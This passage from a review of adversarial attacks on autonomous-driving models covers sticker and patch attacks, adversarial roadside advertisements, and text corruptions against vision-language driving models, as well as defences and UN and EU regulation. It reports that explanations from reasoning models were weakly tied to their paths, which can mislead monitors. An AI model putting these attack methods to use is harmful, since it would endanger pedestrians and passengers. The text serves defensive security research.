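Built-in limits also helped here, but rarely. Very large false commands triggered a cautious fallback mode in 1.8% of runs, and dropped frames triggered an emergency procedure in 2.1%. Neither figure can come from ten runs, so Nguyen and colleagues must have counted over a larger set that they do not describe. The cars had no map or route rule, so the study did not test the protection that worked for TCP.

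In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) fed live data from a full-size Audi Q8 at three junctions to three learned planners. They altered the planners' input, a list of 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and nearby traffic. This moved the predicted final position by up to about 8 metres, whereas the error without an attack was below 0.08 metres. For safety, the planners never controlled the car. The attack also starts after perception, so it assumes that someone has already compromised everything before the planner.

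### Protection inside the model

An end-to-end model that looks at several images in sequence has a kind of memory, which could work like a learned tracker. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The researchers made images to fool a mapping model and then showed them to VAD, an end-to-end planner that the attacker knew nothing about. Images meant to add a false road boundary shifted VAD's planned path by about 0.45 metres on average. The researchers attribute the limited effect partly to VAD's use of several frames.

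A tracker's R and H determine how many missed frames it can tolerate. An end-to-end model's learned memory has no fixed length, so only experiments can show how many missed frames it tolerates, and the number may differ from scene to scene. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, *AD²* (2026) found that intermittently disturbing the camera images significantly degraded the driving of end-to-end agents, although a tracker would often keep following objects through such gaps.

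Memory also does not help when the danger is real. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested VAD and another model, UniAD, in closed-loop traffic. Both scored above 0.8 out of 1 for driving and route completion in ordinary traffic, but did markedly worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

Some newer models generate many possible paths and use a learned component to score them. This component could filter out dangerous paths, but an attacker can target it as well. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch succeeded against all four models tested on a single recorded drive. Over a large set of drives, patches lowered one model's overall driving score by no more than 3.3%, although digital changes to the whole image affected it badly. On the single drive, a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one model without changing its collision rate, so an attack can count as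 successful without causing any danger.

### Models that use language

A *vision-language model* describes what it sees in words and can recommend an action. A *vision-language-action model* also produces the car's path. The 2025 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* reports that these models have clear advantages on Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop driving tests in CARLA. Sun's group took its routes from Bench2Drive.

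Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put adversarial advertisements on a simulated bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The attacker could query the models but did not know how they worked internally. Three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the adversarial advertisements, they gave inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

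Under attack, LeapVAD sometimes mentioned the pedestrian and still advised driving on. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least some frames.

The unsafe recommendations lasted for 6 to 8 frames in a row, and Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring agreement across 3 to 5 frames would fail. They took frames half a second apart, so the errors would also outlast the two-second memory recommended for trackers. The timing is doubtful, however, because at the stated speeds a car passes either patch less than four seconds after the patch comes into view. That leaves room for at most eight frames, but the study reports 8 to 12 per run. The main results also count recommendations and do not include how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

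The models closest to industrial practice are NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write out their reasoning and then produce a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked them through their text input by changing capital letters, scrambling words or adding stray characters. The attacker sees only the models' outputs and cannot insert new instructions. Errors in speech recognition could produce similar text.

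In closed-loop simulation of 50 scenes, the attack made Alpamayo 1 deviate from its path in 72% of drives and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. An attack counted as successful if the car spent a sustained period much further from the reference path than it had with clean text. Successful attacks did not necessarily cause a crash, but they often led to new violations such as leaving the road. The simulator is partly random, so two drives with clean text could also differ. Comparing such drives would make the percentages easier to interpret.

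These results run in the opposite direction from the stop-sign simulations, where the complete vehicle usually cancelled the detector's errors. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested single predictions, they could try many corrupted versions of a text, yet they changed Alpamayo 1's path in only 33.6% of cases. In the closed-loop drives, they applied one random corruption at each step, with no search, and the rate was 72%. The two rates are defined differently, so the size of the gap means little. Closed-loop driving gives a car chances to recover, but the researchers point out that small deviations early in a drive can also accumulate.

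In these tests, the written reasoning was only weakly linked to the path. The reasoning often changed while the path stayed much the same, and some large changes of path came with nearly unchanged reasoning. A passenger or monitoring program that read only the explanation could therefore miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

Ordinary code outside the model again helped, as a short program that tidied the text before the model received it cut the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. The program would do nothing against a patch in the camera image, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

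The table compares the main studies. "Closed loop" means that the model's output moved a simulated or real vehicle.

| Study | What the attacker knows or controls | Outcome | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Vision model's weights; patches in the scene | Closed loop: three agents stopped; two agents resisted steering | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Model's weights, or those of a related version; a screen on the car ahead | Closed loop: 34 of 39 routes hijacked for each of two models | Small car indoors, steering only |
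| Zhang and colleagues, *UniAda* | Model's weights; every pixel | No closed loop: average steering errors of 3.54° to 29.2° | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Full access to model and software, or a projector | Closed loop: steering deviations of up to 0.72 | Small cars at 1 to 2 m/s |
| Mohan and colleagues | Planner's weights and input data | No closed loop: final position wrong by up to about 8 m | Audi Q8, with the planners disconnected from the controls |
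| Fernandez and colleagues | Model's outputs; advertisements by the road | Unsafe recommendations in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames | None |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Model's outputs; its text input | Closed loop: path changed in 72% and 48% of drives | None |

### From research agents to cars in service

NEAT and Rails date from 2021 and TCP from 2022. Wong and colleagues know of no deployed system that uses any of them. They chose from the best open-source entries up to 2023, and the competition has since moved to a new site that lacks its past results. Later entries often add lidar. Researchers have attacked these as well. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes closed-loop experiments with TransFuser, a 2023 agent that combines a camera with lidar.

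The old agents are still useful for studying the code around a model. TCP's rule is a much simpler version of Waymo's validation layer, which tests each proposed path. The Carnegie Mellon result suggests such a layer can stop a steering attack even when the model is completely fooled, provided the layer has information the attacker has not tampered with. It also suggests the layer may fail to prevent a needless stop, which breaks no physical limit and often no traffic law. Tesla's descriptions of FSD are not detailed enough to show whether anything comparable checks its steering.

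The attack rates are unlikely to carry over to commercial models, because these have learned from far more driving than competition entries and outsiders do not have their weights. Neither difference proves that commercial models are safe. The attacks on Alpamayo, a recent model from a large company, did not need its weights, and two patterns made on research models also fooled a commercial car's sign recognition.

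Good evidence on a production system would come from testing a current car on a closed track, with the manufacturer's help. Engineers would record the model's proposed path and the car's actual path to see which part of the system absorbed an error. They would run each attack with the outer checks on and, in simulation, with them off, as Wong and colleagues did with TCP. Each set would need control runs, some with no patch and others with a harmless picture of the same size.

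It takes about 60 drives without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 5%, and the stop-sign simulations used ten. Researchers without the manufacturer's help could still measure whether the car stops or leaves its lane, as Nassi's group did with a Tesla. They would have to report the exact software version, because an update can replace the whole driving model.

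## Which published defences could run in a car

Several published defences are fast enough for a car's computer, but hardly anyone has shown that they improve how a vehicle drives. The best evidence is for AdROD, a 2026 defence that kept a simulated car stopping at altered stop signs. Researchers have tested most of the other defences only on images or sensor recordings, and many of these defences fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

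### Prevention, detection and mitigation

*Prevention* keeps an attack from reaching the model or removes the weakness that the attack exploits. For example, pulse fingerprinting in a lidar prevents some false points. *Detection* raises an alarm when an attack seems to be under way. For example, a program can detect a false car by comparing the lidar with the camera. *Mitigation* makes an attack less likely to succeed, whether or not the system detects it. For example, training a model on pictures of altered signs reduces the effect of stickers.

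A defence can protect a model by lowering the attack success rate, yet fail to protect the vehicle because the violation rate doesn't fall. For example, a defence that recovers a hidden stop sign only in the last 5 metres improves the detector's score, but the car still can't stop in time. The same is true of a defence that recovers the sign in every frame but takes a second to process each one.

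### What happens after an alarm

An alarm alone does not locate the hidden sign. In a level 2 car, the system can alert the driver. A driverless car has to choose whether to ignore the suspect sensor and rely on the others, slow down, or pull over.

Each choice is risky if the alarm is false. The car may hit a real pedestrian if it dismisses them as a phantom, or be hit from behind if it stops for no reason. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose to strand cars.

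A detector with a low error rate can also raise frequent false alarms, because a car processing 20 frames a second processes 72,000 an hour. A detector that is wrong once in 10,000 frames raises about seven false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 72,000 false alarms a day. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours of driving, the detector could be wrong only once in 72 million frames.

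Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a trillion frames, or about once in 1,600 years of driving. But errors tend to persist from frame to frame, as missed stop signs do, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Seven an hour might be fine if each one only switches on some extra computing for a moment, but no taxi company could accept seven emergency stops an hour.

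### The 2022 audit

Shen and colleagues examined nine defences in the eight defence papers they reviewed. Six are detection methods that check for consistency, and three are mitigation methods that try to make the model more robust. None aims at prevention. Shen and colleagues also judged each paper by five properties that would make a defence practical to install.

| Criterion | Why it matters | Papers that meet it |
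|---|---|---|
| Negligible delay | The car has to react in time | 4 of 8 |
| Negligible extra computing | The car's processors may already be fully occupied | 2 of 8 |
| No model training | Training adds work before the defence can be installed | 2 of 8 |
| No additional dataset | Someone has to collect and label the data | 3 of 8 |
| No hardware changes | A new sensor would have to go into every car | 7 of 8 |

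Shen and colleagues could not find enough information to judge the delay of four of the nine defences, so a paper without a mark for delay did not necessarily fail a test. Another defence, which compares stereo cameras with lidar, was too slow to keep up with the sensors. Only one defence, a check on lidar data by Sun, Cao and colleagues, met all five criteria.

The criteria do not cover false alarms or what the car should do after an alarm, although both would matter to anyone deciding whether to install a defence.

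An *adaptive attack* uses full knowledge of a defence to defeat it. Three of the eight papers include one. The phantom-test researchers applied existing adversarial attacks to their own detection model, and the stereo-camera researchers attacked the camera and lidar together. Sun, Cao and colleagues designed attacks against the assumptions behind their defences. All three groups reported that their defences held up. However, each group was testing its own defences, and an outsider might have tried harder to break them.

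Only the phantom study is also on the survey's list of work with system-level tests, and its Tesla drives demonstrated the attack, not the defence.

### Checking sensors, physics and context

To cross-check sensors, software takes a separate list of objects from each one, converts the lists to the same coordinates, matches the objects and looks for conflicts. If the lidar's list includes a car ahead and the camera's list doesn't, at least one of them is wrong.

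Checking one source against another assumes that an attacker cannot falsify both at once. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) discusses this assumption for a system that checks radio messages from other vehicles against a car's own sensors. The system can expose false satellite positions as long as lidar and radar work correctly, but not if the attacker also manipulates them. One proposed remedy is hardware that proves a sensor's output has not been altered. That would stop an intruder from changing the data, but it would not help against a sticker, because the camera's picture of the sticker is genuine.

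Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead lidar, warns that at night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects. A simple cross-check would then dismiss the obstacle as a phantom. The researchers added a thermal camera to their test vehicle. Where the lidar detected a phantom car, the thermal image showed the same temperature as the surroundings. A real car that has been parked for hours might look much the same, so this check could also make the dangerous error of dismissing a real obstacle.

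Other checks test whether a detected object obeys the laws of physics. The lidar check by Sun, Cao and colleagues uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser pulses, so the lidar gets no readings from the area behind it. If many pulses pass through the place where the detector reports a car, the detection is probably false. An attacker could defeat this check by injecting enough points to imitate a solid object. Sato's group later produced more than 6,000 false points on one older lidar, so the check may no longer be reliable for that lidar.

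A defence can also check whether a detected object makes sense in context. A speed-limit sign on a tree is suspicious, and so is a parked car that appears to turn on the spot. Such checks fail if the attacker puts a false object where a real one could plausibly be, and they may reject something real but unusual, such as a temporary sign at roadworks. Zhang and colleagues cite newer checks of this general kind, including ADoPT (2023) and PhyScout (2024), which look for inconsistencies over time.

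All these methods are better suited to false signals than to stickers. A sticker is physically on the sign, so it looks consistent across frames and cameras.

### Does sensor fusion solve the problem?

Of the 48 papers on attacks that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 propose sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing it. Engineers often argue that a car with several kinds of sensor is already protected, because an attacker would have to fool all of them.

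Fusion differs from a cross-check in that its purpose is to produce one answer, whereas a cross-check looks for conflicts. In *early fusion*, software combines the raw data, for instance by placing lidar points on the camera image, and one model processes the result. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector. The software projects the lidar's box b_L into the image and treats it as the same object as the camera's box b_C if

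IoU(projected b_L, b_C) > τ

where IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold.

The designer of a late-fusion system must also decide what to do when only one sensor reports an object. Suppose an attack succeeds against the camera 50% of the time and, independently, against the lidar 10% of the time.

| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
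|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 5% | 55% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 55% | 5% |

If a car accepts objects detected by either sensor, an attacker will struggle to hide a real object but can easily make the car stop for a fake one. Requiring both sensors to detect the object has the opposite effect. A system that weighs the sensors' confidence can balance these risks but can't remove the trade-off.

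Some experiments support fusion. Shen and colleagues report that the check between stereo cameras and lidar still detected attacks that targeted both at once. In the map experiments described earlier, adding lidar weakened an attack on the cameras.

Other experiments show how fusion can fail. A bounding box in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so false lidar points at a different distance along the same line of sight can appear to agree with it. Gupta and Passerone summarise a "frustum attack" in which Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this, testing it on five models with three kinds of camera-lidar fusion. The attack interferes only with the lidar, which shows that an attacker does not always have to fool every sensor. Khan and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which specially made objects interfered with lidar, camera and radar at the same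 time and got past redundancy checks.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) also reports that fused perception can accept an object that does not exist. The evidence comes from digitally inserted signals, like those used for the false pedestrian described earlier.

*AD²* tested TransFuser, a driving model that uses cameras and lidar, in complete simulated drives and altered only the camera images. Blurring every image, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser might, cut TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The undamaged lidar data did not prevent the drop, presumably because the model had learned to depend on both sensors.

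Fusion therefore makes some attacks harder, especially attempts to hide a solid object that the lidar can detect by itself. It does little to prevent attacks on the wording of a stop sign, which only the camera can read.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* teaches a model with examples of attacks. For each training image x with correct answer y, engineers search for the change δ that causes the largest error, then adjust the model's weights θ to reduce that error. In symbols, they choose θ to minimise the average of

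max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where Δ is the set of attacks considered. The method adds no delay on the road because only the weights change. It assumes that real attacks will resemble those in Δ, so an attacker can look for something the engineers left out.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches. This cut the success rates of three stop-sign attacks from 70–85% of images to 15–19%. For patches on people, however, the success rates were 68% and 65%, compared with 69% and 59% without any defence. A manufacturer would need to include many objects and kinds of attack in the training, and might still miss one.

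### Removing suspicious input

Another approach is to clean each image before the model receives it. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) blurs areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because many adversarial patches are full of abrupt changes. Other methods use a neural network to find the patch and paint over it, or a generative model to redraw the whole picture.

These methods rely on a patch looking different from ordinary scenery, but an attacker can use a smoother or more natural pattern. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LGS slightly increased the success rate of a smooth patch, from 37.5% to 41.4%.

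Sun and colleagues tested LGS against their hijacking attack, in which a screen on the vehicle ahead steers the victim. LGS added about 10 milliseconds per frame, well within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames a second. The share of successful hijackings fell from 92.9% to 64.3%, which would fit a drop from 13 to 9 of 14 routes. In four of the failed hijackings, though, the victim still followed the attacker's route for 98% to 99% of the way, so the lower success rate overstates how much LGS changed where the car went.

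Cleaning an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, can take about 200 milliseconds, according to Sun and colleagues. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 3 metres in that time. *DisPatch* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to regenerate the image, and reports better results against hiding attacks than earlier defences. The method improved detection in some unaltered images too. The researchers think this is partly because the diffusion model and the detectors had learned from the same dataset, so the improvement may disappear on other roads.

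Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, testing 11 defences on pedestrian detection against 94 types of patch. Their main measure was average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Under attack, it averaged 31 out of 100 with no defence and 77 with the best method, NutNet. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like normal images. A method called PAD scored 76 but took about 30 seconds per image. The fastest, SAC, took 44 milliseconds and scored 61.

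Adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defences, although Zheng and colleagues found that defences with complex or random elements were relatively robust. In a test with printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, which is how a driver normally approaches a stop sign.

### Certified robustness

The evidence for the defences described so far comes from experiments, so a better attack might still defeat them. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the output in the way the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues called it unexplored in their field in 2022 and expected the amount of computation it needs to be a problem. *DetectorGuard* (2021) had already provided the first such guarantee for object detectors against patches that hide objects, but it was a general method outside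 their survey's scope.

A stronger method followed from Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*. It exploits the fact that a patch has no effect if the model can't see it:

1. The software draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, it blacks out one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. This gives 4k partial images.
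3. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one partial image without it. The detector may find the object there, provided enough of the object remains visible.
4. The software adds these detections to those from the full image and removes duplicates.

With 20 lines in each direction, the detector has to run 81 times per frame, including once on the full image.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check every position that the patch could occupy. Let b be the object's true box and b′ a box that the system reports with the right label. The guarantee is that, whatever pattern the patch contains, some b′ will satisfy

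|b ∩ b′| / |b| > T

where the left side is the share of the object that b′ covers and T is the minimum share. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

However, its main version covers only a single patch of a stated size, such as 1% of the image, and the patch must not cover the whole object. The guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker uses several patches or a larger one. A sticker also takes up more of the image as the car approaches, so it may exceed the size limit just when the car needs to brake.

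The proof also applies only to objects that pass the check, which requires knowing the object's true location. Researchers can therefore count certified objects in a labelled dataset, but there is no way to check on the road whether the sign ahead of a car is certified. DetectorGuard certified only about 10% of the objects in COCO, a common set of everyday photographs, even when the patch was small and far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified roughly two to six times as many across the datasets tested, while performance on ordinary images fell by about 1%.

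Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as an undefended detector. It took about 1.4 seconds per frame on their small vehicle computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 20 metres in that time. Three stop-sign patches still succeeded against it in 60% to 76% of images. This does not contradict ObjectSeeker's proof, which may not have applied to those signs. Wu and colleagues also counted a badly placed box as a success for the attacker, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee is only that a box will cover part of the object.

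Later research, such as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), has extended such guarantees. The time they take is still the main obstacle to using them in a moving car.

### AD² and end-to-end models

Many defences check a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. AD² instead examines the camera images before they enter the model. It compares the overlapping views from the left, centre and right cameras, then compares two consecutive sets of images. A small neural network classifies the latest set as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference, or digitally added "ghost" objects.

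In tests on 4,450 simulated samples, AD² classified every one correctly and raised no false alarm on 1,780 normal samples. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. An older detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate and took 0.26 milliseconds.

The perfect score does not rule out frequent false alarms. Zero errors in 1,780 samples is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. All the samples also came from one simulated route.

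AD² was trained on examples of the same three attacks, on a different route. Two other detectors, which only looked for unusual images, detected every blurred image but none with ghost objects. AD² might therefore miss an attack it has never encountered. Its developers did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, but this argument does not apply to the ghost objects, which were changes to the digital image.

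AD² has not been shown to improve driving either. The researchers ran the attacks in closed loop but tested the detector separately and left the car's response to an alarm for future work. They suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely.

Another agent in their study, Interfuser, has a built-in safety controller that reduced the damage from many attacks. With no attack, however, the agent was so cautious that it kept stopping and ran out of time after 74% of the route. It finished the route under most of the attacks, so a single drive is a poor measure of either the harm an attack does or the protection a defence gives.

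### A defence tested on a moving car

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD in closed loop, and it did improve driving. An attacker usually designs a patch for a particular detector, so AdROD keeps changing the detector. For each frame, it can generate up to ten new versions from random numbers. If Θ is a layer of the original detector's weights, the new layer is

Θ′ = Θ + BA

where B and A are small matrices that a separate network produces. This requires about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for generating all the weights afresh. Each version also receives the image with its pixels shuffled within small blocks, in an order that it has learned to handle. A patch that fools one version may not fool the others, and strong disagreement among them suggests an attack.

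AdROD-I runs all ten versions on every frame. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames, it generates new versions one at a time until one finds the object again. A false alarm in AdROD-II therefore uses some computing time but doesn't stop the car.

In an outdoor test with a printed patch, the attack's average success rate was 2.5% against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Without a defence, the patch succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The defences did less well in a separate vehicle-security challenge with a wider-angle camera, where the attack succeeded in 22% to 35% of cases with a defence and 72% to 76% without one.

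The researchers then simulated a car approaching an altered stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. Without a defence, the car missed more stops at higher speeds. With either version of AdROD, it missed none at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it missed none with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II.

On the vehicle computer, AdROD-I ran at only 5.4 frames a second. It still missed no stops in simulation when perception ran at such low rates, but other tasks, such as reacting to a pedestrian, might suffer. AdROD-II ran at 68.7 frames a second in normal driving and averaged 13.9 under attack.

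Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew everything about AdROD-I except its random numbers. Their highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary attack. A determined attacker may be able to do better. A patch designed against ten versions at once fooled even the undefended detector in less than a third of images, which suggests that the researchers' search for a good pattern largely failed.

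The AdROD paper reports no adaptive attack on AdROD-II. The defence's main weakness is that it reacts only when an object disappears, so it can't recover a sign that the car has never detected. The redesigned stop-sign attacks of 2023 often prevented the car from ever detecting the sign, especially at 30 and 35 mph (48 and 56 km/h), but the AdROD tests went no faster than 40 km/h. The paper also gives no rate of needless stops, and AdROD does not address appearing attacks.

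The table compares the defences that have the most complete results. It gives accuracy without an attack as average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended detector scored 0.562.

| Defence | Extra time | Accuracy or false alarms without an attack | Adaptive test | Better driving in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on stop signs | None | 0.539 | None reported | Not tested |
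| LGS | About 10 ms per frame | 0.472 | Existing defences substantially bypassed in the 2025 comparison | Fewer complete hijackings, but most of the route still followed |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 times the detector's normal time in total | 0.557 | Proof covers any attack within its limits | Not tested |
| AdROD-I | 13.1 times the normal time in total | 0.541 | Up to 25.7% success | Yes, in simulation |
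| AdROD-II | 3% more normally, about 5 times the normal time under attack | Not reported | None reported | Yes, in simulation, with rare missed stops at 40 km/h |
| AD² | 0.16 ms per sample | No false alarms in 1,780 samples | None | Not tested |

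## What vehicles on the road carry and what regulators require

Companies publish a lot about how their vehicles handle broken parts, but little about how they handle altered signs or projected images of pedestrians. UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, does not mention attacks on AI models. It requires manufacturers to consider every relevant risk, which could include a sticker on a stop sign, but lets them judge how serious that risk is.

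### What companies disclose

Some measures, such as encrypted connections, are meant to keep attackers out. Others, such as a second type of sensor for bad weather, are installed for safety but may also weaken an attack. Most of the measures companies disclose are for safety.

Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails, along with backup steering, braking and power. None of these would respond to a hidden stop sign, because the main computer keeps running normally after missing it. Waymo's maps, mix of sensors and validation layer are more likely to help. Its remote staff answer queries sent by the car, but a sign the car has not detected would not trigger a query.

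Waymo has also published parts of its method for building a *safety case*, according to Haque and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Outsiders can learn from the published parts what kinds of evidence the company collects, but not how a car responds to an altered sign.

Tesla's driving computer has contained two processors since 2019, so that one can continue if the other fails. The second processor does not help against a deceptive image if both receive it. Tesla stopped fitting radar to most new cars in 2021 and began leaving out ultrasonic sensors in 2022, so its cars now have fewer independent sensors to check the cameras against.

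Tesla can change its whole fleet quickly through software updates. In 2022 it recalled almost 54,000 cars because their FSD software was designed to roll through some stop signs, and it disabled this behaviour remotely. It could respond to an attack in the same way, but only after someone had noticed the attack and engineers had found a remedy.

Tesla and the supplier Mobileye run bug-bounty programmes to protect against attackers, but these programmes work best for flaws in ordinary software. Mobileye did not consider the phantom images a vulnerability, and a company that takes this view may never pass reports of such images to the engineers who train its models.

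Mobileye's design for driverless cars has one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. This could reveal that a pedestrian is only a projected image, because only the cameras would detect it. Mobileye also introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users. The rules can keep a car from driving too close to a vehicle it has detected, but not to one it has missed.

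Baidu announced its RT6 robotaxi in 2022 with 38 sensors, including eight lidars and 12 cameras, and backups for important hardware and software. Baidu's remote staff can take over driving in an emergency, which makes the remote connection a more valuable target for attackers. Researchers can inspect Baidu's open-source Apollo software, but the public code may differ from the code in the taxis.

These accounts give no violation rate for altered signs or false objects. The companies may have tested their cars against these attacks and kept the results private, since a published list of defences would help an attacker look for gaps. Vehicle approval authorities also normally keep a manufacturer's technical information confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that the cars lack defences, but they have no evidence of how well any defences work.

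### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Many countries, including those of the EU, use *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority checks both the manufacturer and the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its *cybersecurity management system*, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, add protective measures and test them.

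An annex lists the threats that every manufacturer must consider, including intruders on company servers, false messages, corrupted updates and malicious devices plugged into the car. It does not mention adversarial examples or any other attack on an AI model.

Two entries come close. The first is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", and the listed remedy is security controls on systems with remote access. The second is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox, and the listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither remedy would stop a sticker attack, because the attacker never gains access to the car.

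A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those the regulation lists, and must find another measure if the listed one is unsuitable. The regulation seems to cover stickers, at least for a car that drives itself, because it defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and lists effects on the vehicle's safe operation among the possible impacts. A company could argue that a sticker falls outside the regulation, since it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

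Approval authorities must test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. They test a sample, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer has rated high. If the manufacturer rates the risk from stickers as low, the authority may never test for it. The authority can refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive or the manufacturer has done too little testing, but the regulation sets no minimum number of drives and no acceptable violation rate.

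After approval, manufacturers must still monitor their vehicles for attacks, keep the risk assessment up to date and report to the authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data that experts can use to analyse an attack afterwards.

Regulations partly cover data poisoning, because they require manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers and their own staff. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, including how a company identifies, checks and records them. It can help ensure that a car receives the genuine new model, but not that the model recognises an altered sign.

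Regulators are still working on Regulation 155. In April 2026, the UK's *UN R155* presentation (2026) noted that the regulation covers risks from suppliers, but a taxi operator is the manufacturer's customer. If an operator's computers were hacked, they could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. Amendments on remote operation were also under discussion in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations.

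### Rules for automated driving

The EU has had specific rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires these vehicles to detect traffic signs and obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in. Its cybersecurity performance requirements refer to protection from unauthorised access under Regulation 155.

The same regulation covers missed detections under *operational safety*, which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, including those from foreseeable misuse or errors by other road users. An authority might treat putting stickers on a sign as foreseeable misuse, but the text does not settle this. The regulation also compares risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in a similar situation. Human drivers can still read an adversarial sign, so a car that runs it does worse than an ordinary driver would.

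When a serious failure occurs or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres. The car may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. This is sensible after a fault, but an attacker who can trigger the manoeuvre may keep the car stranded for as long as the attack continues.

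A remote operator may request such a stop or confirm a manoeuvre, but is not allowed to drive the vehicle. This limits what an intruder could do through the operator's legitimate controls, but would not stop an intruder who bypassed them.

The Commission's March 2026 amendment to the rules took effect on 24 March and removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026).

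The first global rules for automated driving are nearly in place. A UN forum approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26, for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

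According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, and less on strict test methods with pass and fail limits. This leaves room for new designs and new kinds of evidence, but the safety case can omit an attack that the manufacturer overlooked.

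The benchmark in the new rules is a competent and careful human driver. That could give an authority grounds to ask about stickers, since such a driver would stop despite them. Reporting duties are less likely to help. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal on which cybersecurity issues companies should report, refers to threats to the vehicle's safety-relevant computers (electronic control units), which a sticker does not alter.

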